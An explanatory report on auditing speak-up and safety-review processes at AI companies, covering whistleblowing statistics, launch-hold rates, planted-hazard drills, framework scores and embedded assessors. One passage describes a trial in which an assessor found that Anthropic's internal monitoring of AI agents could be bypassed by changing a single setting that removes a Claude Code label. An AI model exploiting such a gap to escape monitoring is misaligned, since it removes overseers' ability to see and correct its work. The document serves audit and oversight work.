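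Repeated concerns deserve particular attention because they can show that people are reporting problems but nobody is acting on them. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018) quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose ethics hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. Before 2014, nobody investigated them adequately. One scheme prompted more than seven calls over two years and cost the company over $100,000. A proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

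Departures are harder to interpret because the numbers are small. Suppose four of the ten people who objected to a launch left within a year, while 15% of similar colleagues did. If objectors were no more likely to leave than those colleagues, four or more would still leave about 5% of the time. That doesn't prove retaliation, but it is a good reason to call all four and ask why they left.

### Why few reports can mean safety or fear

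Australia's companies regulator, ASIC (2025), surveyed 134 companies about the reports they received through whistleblowing channels in the year to June 2025. Thirty received none, including six with more than 2,500 employees. ASIC notes that staff at a company with no reports may settle problems early, or they may not know about the channel or not trust it.

Some employees may stay silent because reporting is inconvenient. Companies with a web page for reports received a median of 0.32 reports per 100 employees, compared with 0.05 at companies without one, and the gap appeared at companies of every size. But a company that sets up such a page may also encourage reports in other ways.

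Benchmarks differ too widely to settle the question. The median in NAVEX's data was a record 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, and the middle half of organizations received between 0.71 and 4.36. ASIC's median was 0.22. Much of the difference probably comes from which organizations and reports they count. NAVEX leaves out any organization with fewer than ten reports in the year, so the silent companies that ASIC found would not appear in its data. Organizations that also log emails and conversations with managers had a median of 2.36, compared with 1.06 for those that log only hotline and web reports.

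If the companion company has 200 employees, it would expect about three reports a year at NAVEX's median and fewer than one at ASIC's. If reports arrive independently, the chance of a year without any is about 4% at the NAVEX rate and 64% at the ASIC rate, so whether such a year is cause for concern depends on the benchmark.

The director should also ask how many reports concern products, because a hotline can receive many reports without receiving any about a dangerous release. In a large American sample described below, 55% of reports were about personnel matters such as harassment and only 8% were about workplace safety.

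She can learn more by comparing the reports with problems found after launch. Suppose users found ten serious faults in a year. If testers had known about eight of them and reported none, they were probably afraid or thought reporting was pointless. If they had known about none, the company needs better tests, and encouraging them to speak up would do little.

### Do companies with more reports get sued less?

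An article on NAVEX's site says many leadership teams had stated a "goal" of receiving no reports at all, and points out that a company can easily reach it by not telling employees about the reporting system.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports made to over 1,000 public American companies through NAVEX's systems. Companies with more reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were lower. If reports mainly reflected how much was going wrong, those companies should have had more legal trouble.

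The two researchers reported the size of the effect in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). Their figures come from an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. They compared companies one standard deviation apart in how actively they used their internal whistleblowing systems, a typical gap between companies. The more active company had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, it had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less. The researchers found no sign that active use led to more reports to regulators.

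This is a correlation, and good management could be the common cause. Companies that used their systems more were also older and more profitable, and those with weak corporate governance used them less. The researchers controlled for related differences, but they couldn't randomly assign some companies to encourage reports. They also couldn't read the reports, so they don't know how serious the problems were. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of harms, such as loneliness, that victims may never connect to a product.

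The study is still good evidence against treating a rise in reports as a failure. It doesn't justify setting a target for more reports, because a manager can meet the target by asking each team to file trivial complaints.

### No holds in 60 launches

The director learns that nobody has placed a hold in the 60 launches since the company gave testers the authority to do so. She wants to know whether testers can use that authority in practice.

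Let h be the chance that staff place a hold on any one launch. If launches are independent, the chance of seeing no holds in 60 is (1 − h)⁶⁰. When h is 5%, this is

0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6%.

So even if staff would stop one launch in 20, there is almost a 5% chance that they would stop none of these 60. By the usual 95% standard, the record is consistent with a true hold rate anywhere from zero to about 5%. Dividing three by the number of launches gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. With only 12 launches, the limit is about 25%, so we can learn very little from a small company's record.

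The director can rule out some claims. If the head of safety says that testers stop about one launch in ten, and that is true, the chance of 60 launches with none stopped is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%.

But to tell whether staff should have stopped any of the launches, she also needs to know how many had a serious hazard that someone had noticed beforehand. Suppose six did, and staff placed a hold on none of them. By the same calculation, this is consistent with staff stopping up to 39% of such launches, since 0.61⁶ is about 5%. The sample is ten times smaller, but the finding is more worrying, because even at 39% most of the hazardous launches would go ahead.

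A company can make its hold rate look better or worse by changing what it counts as a launch. If 50 of the 60 launches only changed a button's color, the absence of holds is weak evidence about whether the checks work. The director should count only releases that went to full review, and ask who decided which ones did.

### Tracing launches and asking staff

To find those six launches, an auditor has to reconstruct what people knew at the time. She picks some launches at random and adds those that later caused trouble. For each one, she traces the approval back to the evidence behind it, then follows the earliest concern forward to whoever decided on it.

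At the companion company, an auditor could start with the recording of a distressed caller on the evening the memory was wiped. She could then check whether the support worker wrote the call down, whether the note reached the safety team, and whether it was in the file the chief executive saw. If she started with the review file, she could check only what somebody chose to put in it.

Tracing does not catch worries that people only spoke aloud, or studies that nobody ran. Once the harm is known, a reader can easily see a warning in an old message, so she should read the records of launches that went well just as closely. Managers can defeat the method by offering their tidiest launches, adding missing reasons afterward or moving awkward conversations to the phone. She should therefore choose the launches herself and check the system's automatic date records.

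Confidential interviews can fill some of the gaps. Asking an employee to describe the last release they had doubts about invites an account that the interviewer can check, while asking whether they feel free to raise concerns invites a polite yes. She should choose the people, include contractors and former employees, and get the company's written promise not to enforce confidentiality agreements against them for what they tell her. Interviews can still miss the most frightened employees, who may decline, and can give too much weight to someone with a grudge. The company's lawyers might also prepare people beforehand, so she should ask each person whether anyone did.

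An anonymous survey reaches more people and can directly measure how often employees stay silent. It can include questions about whether they noticed a hazard in the past year, whether they told anyone, and whether they got an answer. ASIC found that 58% of the companies it studied hadn't asked employees in the past year for feedback on whistleblowing or speaking up.

Employees who don't answer the survey can affect the result more than those who do. Suppose 120 of the company's 200 employees respond, and 12 of them, or 10%, say they noticed a hazard and told nobody. The true share among all employees is 6% if none of the other 80 kept quiet about a hazard, and 46% if all of them did. The extremes are unlikely, but people who fear that a survey isn't anonymous have good reason both to skip it and to keep quiet about hazards.

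Managers can distort a survey by reminding the team that low scores will reflect badly on everyone. Answers from a team of four can also reveal who wrote what, so an outside firm should hold the responses and combine small teams' results before the company sees anything.

### Planting hazards as a drill

Surveys and interviews depend on what people say about their own behavior. In a drill, the auditor puts a known hazard into a review and watches what happens.

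Soltes tested company hotlines in a similar way, sending four made-up inquiries about bribery, harassment, discrimination and manipulated accounts to nearly 250 companies. One company in five had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced. But over 90% replied in good time, largely contrary to the common suspicion that companies ignore their hotlines. The test couldn't show whether a company would have investigated a real case properly. A director can repeat the simplest part of the test by calling the number in the policy.

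An auditor could test a release review by planting a problem in the file for a routine memory update. The auditor adds a table in which heavy use doubles in the final week of the trial, but leaves "usage stable" in the summary. One person outside the product team knows about the change and blocks the release until the table is removed. Staff know that the company runs drills but not when, and nobody loses pay for missing a planted problem.

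Suppose the auditor plants ten hazards over a year and reviewers catch seven. The best estimate of their catch rate is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 93%, so the company's review could be weak or excellent. If the true rate were 35%, reviewers would still catch seven or more about 3% of the time, and if it were 93%, they would catch seven or fewer about as often.

An improvement would be just as easy to misread. If reviewers catch nine of ten planted hazards the following year, their underlying catch rate may not have changed, because a team with a 70% catch rate would catch nine or ten about 15% of the time. If they caught 70 of 100 planted hazards, the interval for their catch rate would narrow to between 60% and 79%, but few companies could run that many drills without exhausting their reviewers.

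A small drill is more informative when the result is extreme. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, which was enough to show that the screening was failing.

The auditor should also define "caught" before she starts, because a reviewer who notices a hazard may not stop it:

| Stage | Planted hazards that got this far |
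|---|---|
| In the review file | 10 |
| A reviewer noticed it | 7 |
| The reviewer wrote it down | 5 |
| It reached someone who could place a hold | 4 |
| Someone stopped the release | 2 |

Reviewers noticed seven of the ten hazards, so the company could truthfully report a 70% catch rate, even though eight of the ten would have reached users. Reviewers had noticed five of those eight, so training them to read more carefully would help with only the other three.

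Drills test only the hazards that someone thought to plant. Harms that a tester notices gradually, such as lonely people becoming lonelier, are much harder to plant than a doubled figure in a table. Staff can also game a drill by warning each other or by learning what planted errors look like. The worst outcome is that a reviewer mistakes a real hazard for a drill and ignores it, so reviewers should treat every hazard as real until the auditor says otherwise.

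### What a score for speaking up leaves out

Outsiders who can't run a drill often rely on published scores. A 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on speak-up culture. Anthropic and G42 received 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%, while most of the rest got 10% or less.

Anthropic earned its score with specific promises. Staff could anonymously report breaches of the framework to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a separate policy would protect them from retaliation, and reports about the officer would go to the board. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. It has since replaced that version of the framework. The paper discloses that Stelling's organization, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, so readers may want to check G42's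 score against the framework's text.

The researchers scored only what the frameworks contain, so OpenAI got little credit for its separate policy on raising concerns. A high score can overstate what a company does, because the company may not keep its promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed to share its test results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, a public summary of a model's tests and limits. They also scored only whether a process exists, not its quality.

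A score of 90% doesn't show whether anyone has used the anonymous channel, how long they waited for an answer or whether they still work there. But an auditor can use each promise behind the score to design a test. If a framework includes a promise that reports about a senior officer go to the board, she can submit a test report, with the board chair's agreement, and check who receives it.

### Assessors inside the company

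Most outside evaluators of AI have tested models remotely, before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators roughly the access of an employee, usually with a desk in the company's offices. Other industries already do this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant.

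In the first trial of such access, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors the AI agents it uses internally. The monitoring covered only activity that the system labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting could remove that label and leave the agent's work unmonitored. METR called such flaws "highly non-obvious" to someone who doesn't know the company's systems, and a reader of Anthropic's policies could hardly have found this one.

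**Access.** Charnock and colleagues want assessors to have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. Assessors would have access to the systems and internal documents, and could interview staff or watch them in meetings. Charnock and colleagues also want the company to give a specific reason if it refuses a request. METR and Redwood Research had less access than this when they investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. They couldn't query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also needed six days on site instead of the two they had planned.

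**Independence.** An assessor who hopes for another contract, or who has become friendly with the engineers after a year of working with them, may soften a finding. The proposal rules out payment that depends on the result and requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest. It also suggests rotating assessors or having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. Few people are qualified to assess AI, so similarly strict rules could leave some companies without an assessor.

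Assessors also need control over what they publish. The proposal calls for detailed public reports at least every quarter, from which the company may remove sensitive information but not findings it dislikes. OpenAI, by contrast, could remove any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the work. A regulator reading such a report should check who had final approval of the text and whether the assessors say the cuts affect their conclusions.

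**Escalation.** Anthropic fixed one of the faults METR found in less than 24 hours. But METR's public report describes no formal procedure for cases where the company refuses to fix a fault. Charnock and colleagues propose that serious findings go first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body if unresolved, and in exceptional cases to the government. Companies that are free to refuse assessors may be less willing to let them in if findings could be reported to the government.

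The second step depends on directors taking a warning seriously. *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (University of New Hampshire, 2010) describes research in which audit committee members considered anonymous allegations less credible than identical ones with a name attached. They often chose not to investigate the anonymous allegations, especially when these threatened directors' own reputations. An assessor can reduce this bias by showing the board the evidence before saying whether the person who raised the concern gave a name.

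Embedded assessors can miss things too. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the assessors can't see. The October dismissals give OpenAI staff a particular reason to be cautious. Under the proposal, assessors would ideally stay permanently, because AI is advancing quickly and a company's systems can change a lot between visits. If assessors can only visit periodically, unannounced visits are harder for the company to prepare for, but they are also harder to organize securely.

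The proposal focuses on how companies use AI internally, so an assessor who followed it exactly might never look at a voice companion. The director could ask for a wider assignment. In the first week, the assessor would listen to support calls and sit with the testers, and only then open the review file and look for the 19 heavy users.
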